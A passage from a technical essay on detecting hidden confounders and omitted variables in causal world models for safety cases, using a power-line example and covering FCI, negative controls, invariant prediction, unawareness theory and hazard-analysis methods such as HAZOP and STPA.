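The inequality therefore detects an unmodelled pathway from the instrument even though X and Y are confounded. It needs no assumption about the shape of the effects, but X must be discrete. Florian Gunsilius proved in 2021 that data cannot refute an instrument for a continuous X, such as load, without a further assumption such as continuity.

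### Non-Gaussian and nonlinear data

The power line's two columns reveal nothing because its variables are Gaussian. Suppose instead that the weather is either hot or cold, so that Z is +1 or −1, and that a factory is either open or closed, so that V is +1 or −1. Let load be X = 0.6Z + 0.8V. The variance of load and its correlation with air heat are the same as before, and least squares still gives a slope of 1.6. The residual is

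Y − 1.6X = 0.64Z − 0.48V + noise,

which has no correlation with load but contains the same two ingredients. Ni cites a theorem by Darmois and Skitovich that settles what follows. If two sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. Z and V are not, so the residuals depend on load, and a suitable test can detect this.

At loads of −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, the line's temperature averages −2.4, 0.8, −0.8 and 2.4. If effects are linear, load alone cannot produce this pattern, so something must be missing. But a model without any hidden variable also fits perfectly if temperature can rise, fall and rise again as load increases. An engineer would reject that model because more current never cools a line. Detecting the hidden variable here therefore requires some knowledge of the mechanism as well as non-Gaussian data.

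Methods for nonlinear effects often assume that Y equals some function of X plus noise that is independent of X. If no function from X to Y or from Y to X leaves residuals that are independent of its input, this model is wrong, possibly because X and Y have a hidden common cause. Ni points out that an unrecorded intermediate step between X and Y can also violate the model, and that a badly fitted curve leaves dependent residuals even when the causal direction is right.

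| Signature | Records needed | Main assumptions | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of independences (FCI) | A separate influence on each of two variables | Faithfulness; neither variable affects the other | A hidden common cause of the two |
| Tetrad constraint | Four effects of one cause | Linear effects, separate noise | A hidden cause of all four |
| Verma's constraint | Four variables in a known order | Most of the graph is known; the equality is no coincidence | A hidden common cause in place of a direct effect |
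| Violated instrumental inequality | Instrument, discrete cause, outcome | None about the shape of effects | A route from the instrument that bypasses the cause |
| Dependent residuals, non-Gaussian data | Two variables | Linear effects | A hidden common cause |
| Dependent residuals, curved effects | Two variables | Independent noise added to the effect | A hidden common cause or an unrecorded intermediate step |

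### Tests on data with known answers

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, extend a test for linear non-Gaussian data to curved relationships. They regress the outcome on the treatment and the recorded covariates twice, the second time giving more weight to cases with extreme values. They infer a hidden confounder if the two sets of coefficients differ significantly. In the example of hot and cold weather, the ordinary slope is 1.6 and the slope weighted by the square of load is 1.71.

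The test's accuracy was measured using six characteristics from real records of twin births. Three were treated as hidden, and an artificial treatment and outcome were calculated from all six so that the strength of the confounding could be set. With 1,000 records per run and 30 runs per setting, the test raised no false alarms and detected more than 95% of cases at a strength of 1 or above. The AUC is the chance that the test scores a confounded dataset above an unconfounded one, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.507 at a strength of 0.25 and 0.980 at a strength of 0.5.

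Chen and colleagues also claim that, with unlimited data, the coefficients differ if and only if there is a hidden confounder. Their proof relies on non-Gaussian data. On the original power line, both regressions give 1.6. The claim seems too strong even for non-Gaussian data, because a regression flexible enough to fit the average outcome everywhere gives the same answer under any weights. The test can therefore detect a confounder only if the confounder gives the average outcome a shape that the chosen functions cannot fit, and it would also flag such a shape if something else caused it. The linear version of the test had this problem in their experiments, raising many false alarms on curved data.

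In *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery*, Adedayo (2026) tests whether a time-series analysis is missing something by checking whether the inferred causal graph changes when older records are added. The graph should not change if the recorded variables capture the whole state of the system. Adedayo simulated ten variables over 2,000 time steps and inferred their graph using between one and seven past steps. Without a hidden variable, the graph did not change in any of ten repeats. With a slowly varying hidden driver, it changed in all ten repeats under one inference method and in eight under another. Adedayo had also planned to test omitted history without a hidden variable, but discarded those simulations because some became numerically unstable.

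The diagnostic was inconclusive on real data. In recordings of neurons from four zebrafish larvae, adding one more past step reduced the number of inferred edges by 8% to 27%. Adedayo then simulated 200 datasets per recording from a fitted model with one step of memory, and none of the eight comparisons was significant. In at least six of them, every simulated dataset was at least as unstable as the real one. The fitted model also matched the recordings poorly, because its residuals were still correlated over time. Even a significant result would not have established a hidden driver, since measurement error, a changing environment or too few past steps can have the same effect.

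The broadest comparison is in *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026). FoundCause is a neural network trained on artificial datasets with known causal graphs. It estimates the probability that each pair of columns in a table shares a hidden cause. Blöbaum and colleagues deleted 15% of the variables from datasets with known graphs, then compared FoundCause with FCI and with CDFM, another pretrained network.

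Each method's F1 score combines *precision* (the share of flagged pairs that are confounded) with *recall* (the share of confounded pairs that the method flags). A perfect method scores 1. When hub variables, which have at least two direct effects, were deleted from five networks, FCI did best with an F1 of 0.202. When variables were deleted at random from 14 datasets, FoundCause did best with 0.087, and two datasets accounted for most of that score.

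Flagging every pair would have scored about 0.31 in the first comparison and 0.10 in the second, so these scores are worse than they look. However, F1 tends to be low when few pairs are confounded. On the hub networks, FCI's flags were right 48% of the time, compared with about 19% for random guesses, but FCI found only 14% of the confounded pairs. When variables were deleted at random, all three methods had a precision between 5.8% and 6.5%, barely above the 5.4% expected from guessing.

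The design explains part of the low score. A correct FCI output never flags a confounded pair if one variable causes the other, as load causes line temperature. Leaving out such pairs raises the best scores to 0.228 and 0.158. Blöbaum and colleagues also ran FCI with a test for linear Gaussian data even on categorical data, where another test might have done better.

In a check more relevant to finding omissions, Blöbaum and colleagues put the deleted variables back and ran FCI and FoundCause again. FoundCause flagged 19.0% of pairs when the common causes were in the table and 19.2% when they were missing. FCI flagged 5.0% and 5.4%. On average, then, the flags did not distinguish a missing common cause from one in the table.

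### How much data would be enough

One reason for such errors is that faithfulness can nearly fail. Suppose the two districts have no hidden common cause and the first load affects the second, with a correlation of 0.4. The factory's schedule has a correlation of 0.5 with the first load, so its correlation with the second is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With 100 records, a test at the 5% level misses this correlation in about half of all samples. FCI then wrongly rules out an effect of the first load on the second, and is likely to report a hidden cause that doesn't exist. With 1,000 records this error almost disappears, but the test would still miss a correlation of 0.06 about half the time.

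James Robins and colleagues proved in 2003 that no procedure for inferring causal effects can be *uniformly consistent* when there may be hidden confounders, even if we assume faithfulness. A procedure is uniformly consistent if some sample size is large enough to keep its chance of error low for every possible truth. But for every sample size, there are two distributions that imply different causal effects and cannot be reliably told apart with that much data. Under its assumptions, FCI has the weaker property of being *pointwise consistent*, which means that for any given truth, its chance of error goes to zero as records accumulate.

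For a safety case, this means that nobody can say in advance how many records FCI needs to give a trustworthy answer. Ni notes that uniform guarantees often require the relevant associations to differ from zero by some minimum amount. An engineer could assume such a minimum, but it has to come from outside the data, like the maximum strength in a sensitivity analysis. Blöbaum and colleagues consider near-violations of faithfulness common.

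Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved a related limit in 2020 on tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. If such a test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time when X and Y are dependent given Z, so it is useless. The reason resembles Freedman's argument about continuity. We can alter the distant decimal places of Z so that they encode the value of X. Anyone who knew Z exactly would then know X, so Y could add no information, and conditional independence would hold. But the altered data look just like the original data, so a test that rejected independence for the original would also wrongly reject it for the altered data.

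Practical tests assume that such distributions do not occur. Shah and Peters proposed a test that predicts X and Y from Z and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It is valid if both predictions are accurate enough, which an engineer can at least assess. Shah and Peters's theorem does not apply to the three independences that revealed the confounder in the four-variable example, because all three were unconditional.

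### The dispute over the deconfounder

In 2019, Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed the *deconfounder*, a method intended to reconstruct hidden causes from their traces in the data and correct for them. It is meant for problems with many possible causes of one outcome, such as the many genes that might affect a trait. The analyst fits a model in which a few hidden factors explain why the causes are correlated. After checking that the causes are independent given these factors, the analyst estimates the factors for each case and adjusts for them as if they were recorded confounders. Wang and Blei assumed that no hidden confounder affects only one of the causes, since such a confounder would leave no trace in the correlations. They argued that this is weaker than the usual assumption that there are no hidden confounders.

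Alexander D'Amour replied in the same year with counterexamples. Even when the data determine the factor model completely, they may fit many different combinations of causal effects and confounding. In the power line example, suppose the company records the load of each district, which equals air heat plus independent noise, and wants to know how the average load affects a shared line. With few districts, the company can estimate air heat only roughly from the loads, so some confounding remains. With very many districts, the average load nearly equals air heat, so the records contain almost no evidence about their separate effects on the line.

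Elizabeth Ogburn, Ilya Shpitser and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen rejected the premise of Wang and Blei's method. A variable that makes the causes independent of each other need not remove their confounding with the outcome. The recorded data cannot show that it does, because every distribution of recorded data is compatible with both confounding and its absence. Wang and Blei replied that their theorems rest on further assumptions, including that the hidden factors can be determined from the causes, and later restated the theory to make those assumptions clearer.

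The critics have the stronger argument where safety is concerned. The deconfounder may work well where its extra assumptions hold, but checking the factor model tests only how the causes relate to each other. Even if the model fit well, a company's records could not confirm that its slope was free of confounding.

### What a detected confounder reveals

Ni separates the goal of recovering causal relations despite hidden variables from that of reconstructing the hidden variables themselves, because evidence of confounding need not identify the confounder. In the four-variable example, FCI shows that something affects the loads in both districts. Hot weather, an evening tariff, a televised football match, or all three together would produce this pattern. The data also don't determine how strongly the hidden cause acts on each load, because the covariance of 1 fixes only the product of its two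 effects, which might be 1 and 1 or 1.25 and 0.8.

The finding rules out many candidates, because the missing cause must affect both districts and be unrelated to the factory's schedule and the tram timetable. Somebody who knows the districts, or an AI system that can suggest hidden factors, still has to propose a specific cause. The company can then record it and check whether the association between the loads disappears.

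## Experiments, negative controls and comparisons across settings

A company that doesn't know what its model omits can still test the model by setting the load itself. Where that is too dangerous or expensive, analysts search existing records for something close to an experiment.

### Randomising the load

Suppose the company lets a random number generator choose the load on its power line for a few hours on each of several days. The load no longer depends on the weather, so it is no longer correlated with air heat, and the bias disappears. Least squares now gives a slope of 1.0, down from 1.6 in the old records. This separates the three models that fitted the old records equally well, because each predicts a different slope.

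The experiment can be small. If the company treats 1.6 as known, which is reasonable with thousands of old records, the number of trials it needs is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 / 0.6² = 44.

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power. The 2 is the variance of line temperature at a given load when the load is random (1 from the air and 1 from the noise), and 0.6 is the gap between the slopes. As with monitoring, the trials count as independent only if they take place on days with unrelated weather.

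This comparison works even if nobody has thought of air temperature. It shows that the slope is wrong but not why, though the new residuals are a better clue to the cause. They contain the full variance of air heat, which is 1, instead of only the 0.64 that load did not predict. Even if the two slopes had agreed, the model might still have been incomplete. Two confounders can bias a slope in opposite directions so that their biases cancel out, and an omitted variable unrelated to load leaves the slope unchanged.

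### Testing for a missing pathway

Randomising a cause reveals its total effect on an outcome. To find out whether some of that effect takes a route missing from the model, an experimenter also has to block the routes the model includes. To test the model in which load heats the line and the heat makes it sag, an engineer could hold the temperature of a test span constant with cooled air, vary the current at random and measure the sag. If the sag changes with the current, the current must affect it by some route other than temperature, such as magnetic forces between neighbouring conductors.

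It is tempting to skip the cooling and adjust for temperature statistically, but this can produce a pathway that doesn't exist. Suppose a cause X affects an intermediate variable M, which affects Y, and a hidden variable U affects both M and Y:

M = X + U + noise, Y = M + U + noise.

If the terms on the right other than M are independent and each have variance 1, regressing Y on M and X gives Y = 1.5M − 0.5X. X seems to lower Y directly, even though it has no direct effect and the experimenter randomised it. When the experimenter also sets M, Y no longer varies with X, which correctly shows that X has no direct effect.

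An engineer can test every possible arrow into one outcome at once by setting all the other modelled variables independently at random. The outcome will then depend on one of those variables only if that variable affects it by a route that bypasses the others. Ten such experiments would cover a model with ten variables, if each variable could be set. The drug-therapy program has no arrow from one dose to the absorption of the next. To test for one, researchers could randomise the first dose and measure how patients absorb a fixed second dose. They would miss the irritated gut if it took five doses to develop. They could also miss a pathway that operates only at values of the other variables that the experiment didn't include.

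Omitting an intermediate variable from a causal path is less serious than omitting the whole path. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, show that if X affects Y through an unrecorded variable H, a model with a direct arrow from X to Y stays correct across different settings, as long as nobody intervenes on H. This condition matters in a safety case because an AI controller may be able to act on H in ways human operators never could.

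### Negative controls

A *negative control* is an outcome that the cause cannot affect but that a confounder probably would. If the cause is still associated with that outcome, something else must connect them. For example, the power company could attach a thermometer to a disconnected line beside the live one. Load cannot heat a line that carries no current, but the disconnected line's temperature would still rise by 0.6 for each unit of load on the live line, because the weather affects both load and the line's temperature. If the company also assumed that the air heats both lines equally, it could subtract 0.6 from its fitted slope of 1.6 and estimate the effect of load as 1.0.

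Researchers used this method to test claims about influenza vaccines. Studies of American health plan records had estimated that vaccination prevented 47% of deaths from all causes among elderly people, according to *Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations*. In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, Jackson and colleagues (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared the vaccinated with the unvaccinated before, during and after each influenza season. A vaccine can't prevent influenza deaths when influenza isn't circulating, so the relative risk of death outside the season should have been close to 1.

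| Period | Relative risk of death (95% interval) | Relative risk of pneumonia hospitalisation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

The vaccine appeared to work best before influenza season, when there was little or no influenza for it to prevent. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to account for the whole association during the season. They also tried the usual correction of adjusting for recorded variables, in this case mostly diagnosis codes, but this moved the estimates further from 1 in every period.

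The result also helps to estimate how strong a hidden variable could plausibly be, which sensitivity analysis leaves open. If the vaccine did nothing before the season, hidden differences alone produced a relative risk of 0.39. Inverting this to 2.56 and applying the E-value formula gives an E-value of 4.57, compared with 2.97 for the association during the season. Confounding in ordinary medical records was therefore much stronger than the typical E-value of around 1.8 that epidemiologists have reported.

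A negative control is less reliable for correcting a bias than for detecting it. Dividing the relative risk during the season by the relative risk before it gives 0.56/0.39 = 1.44, which would mean the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. This correction would be valid only if the bias were the same in both periods. The bias probably faded as the frailest unvaccinated people died, which would also explain why the association was weakest after the season.

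*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, describes two objections to this interpretation. Hak and colleagues suggested that some influenza circulates in the months around the season, and Nichol and colleagues pointed out that vaccination is common among frail patients. Influenza outside the season is a weak explanation because it should produce a smaller effect before the season than during it. The review also cites an analysis by Wong and colleagues in which the off-season effect disappeared when they used an instrumental variable.

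A 2008 study with better data, reported by the medical news service MDedge, supported the same conclusion. Vaccinated people seemed to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the influenza season, but this difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for frail and sick patients. Still, the only large placebo-controlled trial in people aged 60 and over found that the vaccine prevented 58% of confirmed influenza cases with symptoms, though the trial covered a single season.

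Analysts can use a negative control as a target, adding variables until the impossible effect disappears. Dagan and colleagues refined their analysis of a COVID-19 vaccine in roughly this way. However, once a model has been tuned to pass a control, passing it is no longer independent evidence. A control also detects only confounders that affect it. If the company postpones maintenance in busy months, worn joints will heat the live line when load is high, but they will not change the temperature of the disconnected line.

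### The hormone-therapy discrepancy

The Women's Health Initiative, an American study of women past menopause, included both an observational study and a randomised trial of combined hormone therapy. Early analyses of the observational data suggested that the therapy protected women against coronary heart disease and stroke. The trial found that it increased the risk, so the observational model was wrong about the direction of the effect.

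*Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) attributes the discrepancy mainly to how women entered the observational study. Many users had started the therapy before they enrolled, and a woman who had a heart attack soon after starting was unlikely to be among them. Suppose, for example, that 1% of women have a heart attack each year, and that the therapy doubles this risk in the first year but has no effect afterwards. Among 10,000 women who start, 200 have a heart attack in the first year instead of 100. A study that enrols users only after that year would miss these 100 extra heart attacks. If the early heart attacks also removed the most vulnerable women, the remaining users would have fewer heart attacks than non-users, and the therapy would look protective.

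Prentice and colleagues addressed this in 2005 by counting only women who started the therapy shortly after enrolling. Demirel and colleagues repeated the correction and tried to identify the remaining kinds of bias. For each type of patient, they calculated how far the observational prediction was from the trial's. They then checked whether the error was larger for patients whose treatment, outcome or inclusion in the study was hard to predict from the records. A hidden confounder should make both treatment and outcome less predictable where the error is large. If the two populations differ only in something unrecorded, just the outcome should be less predictable there.

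Before the correction, the error was related to inclusion, treatment and outcome, which is consistent with women entering the data according to both treatment and outcome. Afterwards, its relationships with inclusion and treatment weakened, but its relationship with outcome did not. Demirel and colleagues suspect that the women in the trial also differed from those in the observational study. When they hid age and menopausal status from the analysis, the signs of confounding increased, as they should have. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the accepted explanation when they tested the method, and the method's theory assumes that the data arise in a particular way.

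This case shows that a world model can omit something that no list of physical causes would reveal. A model could include every relevant fact about hormones and arteries and still get the sign of the effect wrong if it left out the rule that decided which women appeared in the records. The power company would make the same mistake if it deleted the histories of lines that had burned out.

Observational studies do not always fail like this. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, cites a comparison of medical studies from 1985 to 1998 that found little evidence that observational results differed systematically from those of randomised trials. It also cites research on advertising in which observational methods often failed to measure the true effect. *Using public clinical trial reports to evaluate observational study methods* (2020) notes that a trial and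 an observational study can find effects in opposite directions even when both methods work, if they study different populations and the treatment affects people differently.

### Comparing environments

Conditions often differ between places or periods without anybody running an experiment. Suppose the company's records come from a district where load is X = 0.6Z + 0.8V, with Z the air heat and V local factory activity, both with variance 1. In a second district, factory activity affects load twice as strongly, so X = 0.6Z + 1.6V. The effect of load on the line's temperature is 1.0 in both districts, but the fitted slope is 1.6 in the first and 1.21 in the second, where air heat accounts for less of the variation in load. If load alone determined temperature apart from noise, the two slopes would agree.

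*Invariant causal prediction* turns this idea into a search for causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that an outcome's relationship to its complete set of direct causes stays the same when other things change. The procedure is:

1. Take data from two or more environments that differ in some way other than a direct intervention on the outcome.
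2. For every subset of the recorded variables, fit the outcome and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same in every environment.
3. Keep the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

If the assumptions hold and the tests use a 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable kept is a real cause. The analyst doesn't need to know what changed between the environments. If no subset passes, as would happen with enough data from the two districts, at least one assumption is probably false. A hidden confounder is one obvious possibility.

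Peters and colleagues also describe a weaker test that allows for hidden confounders. The test is whether some slope g gives Y − gX the same distribution in every setting, and this remainder need not be independent of X. With g = 1.6, the remainder's variance is 1.64 in the first district and 2.33 in the second. With g = 1.0 it is 2 in both, and no other slope makes the variances equal. The company could therefore recover the true effect without running an experiment or measuring the outdoor temperature.

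This works because the districts differ in their factories. If they differed in their weather instead, with air heat twice as variable in the second district, the same search would return a slope of 2.67, a larger error than the original one. The fitted slopes would still differ, at 1.6 and 1.88, so the company would know something was wrong. To repair the model, the company would also need to know that the hidden variable behaves the same way in both districts.

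Slopes can also differ for innocent reasons, such as thicker cables in one district. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, designed a test that tolerates such differences. They assume that whatever sets the cause and whatever produces the outcome vary *independently* from one environment to the next. Suppose each district has its own base load a, depending on its industry, so that X = a + 0.6Z + 0.8V. At a given load, the line's average temperature is then

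1.6X − 0.6a.

In a district with a higher base load, the same total load suggests cooler weather. The second term therefore makes temperature at a given load depend on the district's usual load, which would not happen without the hidden air heat. Cable thickness might raise or lower temperatures in each district, but it will not produce this pattern if it is unrelated to industry.

To detect the pattern, their test takes two cases from each environment and checks whether the cause in one case helps to predict the outcome in the other, after accounting for that other case's own cause and the recorded confounders. In simulations without confounding, its false alarm rate stayed at about 5%, while the rate kept rising for a test based on the assumption of identical outcomes across environments. The test needs many environments because each contributes only one data point to any single comparison,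 and it loses power as the number of recorded confounders grows.

In *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) followed this with a method that fits one model of the cause and another of the outcome in each environment, then tests whether the models' coefficients vary together across environments. On records of twin births, with American states as the environments and an artificial treatment and outcome, it detected hidden confounders more often than the earlier test. However, it raised too many false alarms when the fitted models had the wrong shape, such as straight lines for curved data.

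The assumption of independence is doubtful for anything that people design. Engineers install thicker cables where they expect heavier loads, so temperature at a given load would be lower in busy districts even if the weather had no effect. Karlsson and Krijthe accept that a rejection may mean dependent mechanisms rather than confounding. Their earlier paper argues that a failure to reject at least means there are no hidden confounders. That seems too strong, because the test often missed confounders in the paper's simulations when there were few environments.

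In 2026, Borriero and colleagues extended these comparisons to several outcomes at once. They simulated a system with eight recorded variables, three hidden ones and two outcomes. With data from two environments, their procedure identified the correct set of causes in 92% of 50 repeats. This is probably a best case, because they generated the data from the kind of linear Gaussian model that their test assumes.

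### Limits of experiments

The company won't overheat a working power line as an experiment, but it could add small random changes to the load its customers demand. If these changes had a tenth of the load's usual standard deviation, it would need about 3,600 trials instead of 44 to detect the gap, even after adjusting for customers' demand. That is practical if a controller can make a change every few hours. But small changes around ordinary loads would not expose a mechanism that starts only near the ceiling, such as metal softening and staying stretched.

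A simulator lets people run dangerous trials safely, but it can't reveal a cause that its builders left out. If the company randomised the load in a simulator built from its own model, a million trials would return a slope of 1.6 with a tiny margin of error. Simulated trials show what a model implies, but they provide no evidence about air heat unless the simulator includes it.

Real experiments cover only the conditions in which they took place. In the earlier example where wind changes how strongly load heats the line, the slope is 1 + 0.5V, where V describes the wind. A randomised trial gives a slope of 1.5 if V is 1 throughout and 0.5 if V is −1 throughout. Each result is correct for the days of its trial.

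A model may predict a treatment's effect for each combination of continuous characteristics, such as age and weight. An experiment can show that the model's error exceeds chosen limits for some combination. But Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that, without further assumptions, no test can confirm that the error stays within those limits for every combination, even within the conditions the experiment covers. Without them, any test that wrongly confirms a bad model at most 5% of the time will also confirm a good one at most 5% of the time.

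The proof adds a narrow spike to the model's error. Suppose the company's model is right except in a small range of wind speeds that occurs 0.01% of the time, when the line vibrates and overheats. A thousand randomised trials would miss that range about 90% of the time. The company could find this spike with more trials, but any finite number of trials could miss a narrower one. The theorem still allows the company to check the *average* effect of load to within a reasonable margin, but a safety specification may have to hold at every wind speed.

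Fawkes and colleagues explain that, in sensitivity analysis, experiments can establish a minimum for the strength of hidden confounding but not a useful maximum. To get a maximum, analysts must assume that the error changes smoothly from one kind of case to the next. Fawkes and colleagues use a Gaussian process for this, which also lets them extend their estimates to cases outside the experiment. The trials cannot establish that such an assumption is true, but an engineer can defend it if they know why a line's behaviour should change gradually with wind speed.

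Finally, an experiment reveals only effects that somebody measures. If the company ran its 44 trials by switching customers, including the hospital, on and off at random, the experiment might harm patients without the harm appearing in its data.

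## Critics that propose missing variables

The power company could learn from trials with random loads that its slope is wrong, but it can't add air temperature to the model until someone thinks of the weather. A critic, which may be an engineer, a hazard checklist or an AI system, proposes such missing variables. Economists who study unawareness have shown why the critic needs more than the model's own vocabulary to do this.

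### Unawareness in a single state space

An engineer who has never considered the weather is *unaware* of it and, unlike one who is unsure whether tomorrow will be hot, has no probability to give. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes someone who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. This person does not know that the regulations forbid it, or that they lack this knowledge.

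Can an ordinary state-space model describe such a person? Let Ω be the set of all states. An event is a set of states, so "the line is too hot" is the set of all states with a line temperature above the ceiling. For any event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows E, U(E) is the set in which the person is unaware of E, and ¬ stands for "not". Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms:

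- *Plausibility*: U(E) lies inside both ¬K(E) and ¬K¬K(E). Someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it.
- *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) is empty. People may know that something has escaped them, but never which event it is.
- *AU introspection*: U(E) lies inside U(U(E)). Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

State-space models normally add *necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the person always knows that one of the model's states is the true one. The theorem is that U(E) is then empty for every E, so the person is never unaware of anything. The proof is short:

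1. Take any state in U(E). By AU introspection, it is also in U(U(E)).
2. Apply plausibility to the event U(E). The state must be in ¬K¬K(U(E)).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. The state is therefore in ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation, ¬K(Ω) is empty, so there was no such state.

A much weaker assumption than necessitation causes nearly the same problem. If people know trivial truths about any event they are aware of, such as that it either happened or didn't, then anyone who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing. Such a model cannot represent an engineer who understands load but has never thought of the weather.

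Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to states serving as both the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and the descriptions available to the person in the model. Someone who is unaware of a possibility should have poorer descriptions than the analyst. Logicians have since avoided the result by slightly weakening one of its axioms.

The theorem is about how to represent people, so it proves nothing about any particular verifier. But a world model's states also serve both as a description of the environment and as the list of situations the verifier has to consider. If the states contain only load and line temperature, no set of states means "the air is hot", and no calculation on those states can return that answer.

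### Richer spaces and expected surprises

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) repaired the theory by using several state spaces. Each space has its own vocabulary, and richer spaces project onto poorer ones by dropping details. On a hot afternoon, the full state might be a load of 2, an air temperature of 1.2 and a line temperature of 3.2. In the company's space, this becomes a load of 2 and a line temperature of 3.2. "The air is hot" is neither true nor false there, because that space's vocabulary does not include air temperature.

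This blocks the proof at its third step. A statement about air heat, or about somebody's unawareness of it, can now be true or false only in spaces that include air heat, so step 3 yields only the states in those spaces instead of the set of all states. The company can fail to know trivial truths about air heat while knowing plenty about load. The framework can also represent several people at once, such as the company's modellers, who have overlooked air heat, and a line engineer who knows about it and knows that they have overlooked it.

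The company needs a critic like that engineer, but the framework does not provide one. An analyst has to write down the richer space first, which requires already knowing what the company is missing.

Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, model people who expect to discover consequences that they cannot yet imagine. Their theory lets an observer infer from a person's choices how likely the person thinks such a discovery is, and how good or bad they expect it to be. For example, a company that pays for more spare capacity than any listed hazard would justify is behaving as if it expects an unpleasant surprise.

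The same economists had earlier studied how beliefs should change after the surprise. In Karni and Vierø (2010), *Reverse Bayesianism*, the probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one. Suppose the company attributes overheating to excess load with probability 0.6, a faulty cable joint with probability 0.3 and a bad thermometer with probability 0.1. It then learns of a new cause and gives it a probability of 0.2. The first three probabilities fall to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, so excess load remains twice as probable as a faulty joint.

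The rule is reasonable when a discovery is irrelevant to the existing hypotheses, but discovering an omitted confounder changes their relative plausibility. Once the company thinks of air heat, for example, a true slope of 1.0 should become more plausible compared with 1.6, because the company now has an explanation for the difference.

### None of the above

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty in Bayesian reasoning. Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists should keep some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis*, which holds that none of the theories on their list is true. If H is the company's model and C is the catch-all, Bayes's theorem gives

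P(H | data) = P(data | H) P(H) / [P(data | H) P(H) + P(data | C) P(C)].

The company can choose P(C), say 5%, but P(data | C), the probability of the data if something else is true, is hard to determine. It is an average over the predictions of all the models nobody has written down, weighted by how plausible each one is. Those models make different predictions, and nobody knows the weights.

The missing number can greatly change the company's confidence in its model. Suppose the model gives a month's readings a probability of 0.001. If the catch-all also gave them 0.001, the company would stay 95% confident in its model. If the catch-all gave them 0.1, confidence would fall to 16%, and if it gave them 0.00001, confidence would rise to 99.9%. Without the missing number, the posterior could be anywhere between about 2% and 100%.

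Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that scientists should compare only the hypotheses they have formulated, because the ratio of two posterior probabilities does not involve the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the formulated ones is true. A misspecification test also avoids the catch-all, since it needs only the predictions of the model under test. It can reject a model even when nobody has a better one, but it cannot show how probable the model is.

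An engineer can reserve probability for outcomes the model doesn't anticipate, and can bound the effect of a missing variable without naming it by assuming a maximum strength. To add the variable to the model, a critic has to name something the model has no term for. The critic's vocabulary is also finite, so a variable may still be missing when the critic proposes none.

### Structured hazard analysis

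Safety engineers have long used checklists to prompt people to name factors they might otherwise miss. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) grew out of work at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s. A team goes through a design section by section and combines each parameter with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For each combination, the team discusses what could cause the deviation and what would happen next.

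Two parameters and seven guide words give the power company only 14 combinations to consider. When the team lists causes of "more temperature", anyone who has worked through a summer would probably mention the weather. When it lists consequences of "no load", someone may mention the hospital. Neither weather nor hospitals appear in the guide words, so the resulting list depends on who is in the room.

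System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method by Nancy Leveson of MIT. Analysts begin with the losses that the people affected want to avoid, then draw a diagram of what controls what. For each control action, they consider four possible faults. The controller might not act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue too long. They then look for possible causes of each fault, including errors in the controller's model of the process.

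That last item makes STPA unusually well suited to finding omissions in a world model. An analyst who considers a load cut that stops too soon has to explain why the controller would stop, and one explanation is that it overestimates how much the line will cool. The omission of the hospital is harder to find. The hospital enters the analysis if somebody lists the loss of supply to patients at the beginning, but a team that lists only damage to equipment may never reach it.

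The evidence on how many real hazards these methods find is weak. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found everything the others found and more. They also report that in some cases only STPA identified the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. This is impressive if the comparisons were fair, but the claim comes from the method's developers. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) found that STPA and FMEA, an older method of working through the ways each component can fail, gave similar results when applied to the same system for avoiding car collisions.

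Neither comparison measures completeness, because that would require a list of all the hazards. Combining the results of two methods cannot reveal hazards that both missed. Later accidents are a more independent check, but they overrepresent missed hazards, because precautions prevent many of the accidents that the known ones would have caused. Suppose a team finds 90 of 100 equally dangerous hazards, and its precautions prevent 95% of the accidents that those 90 would have caused. For every 10 accidents from the hazards it missed, there will be 4.5 from the ones it found, so more than two thirds of the accidents will come from the missed hazards.

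### Language models and gaps in causal graphs

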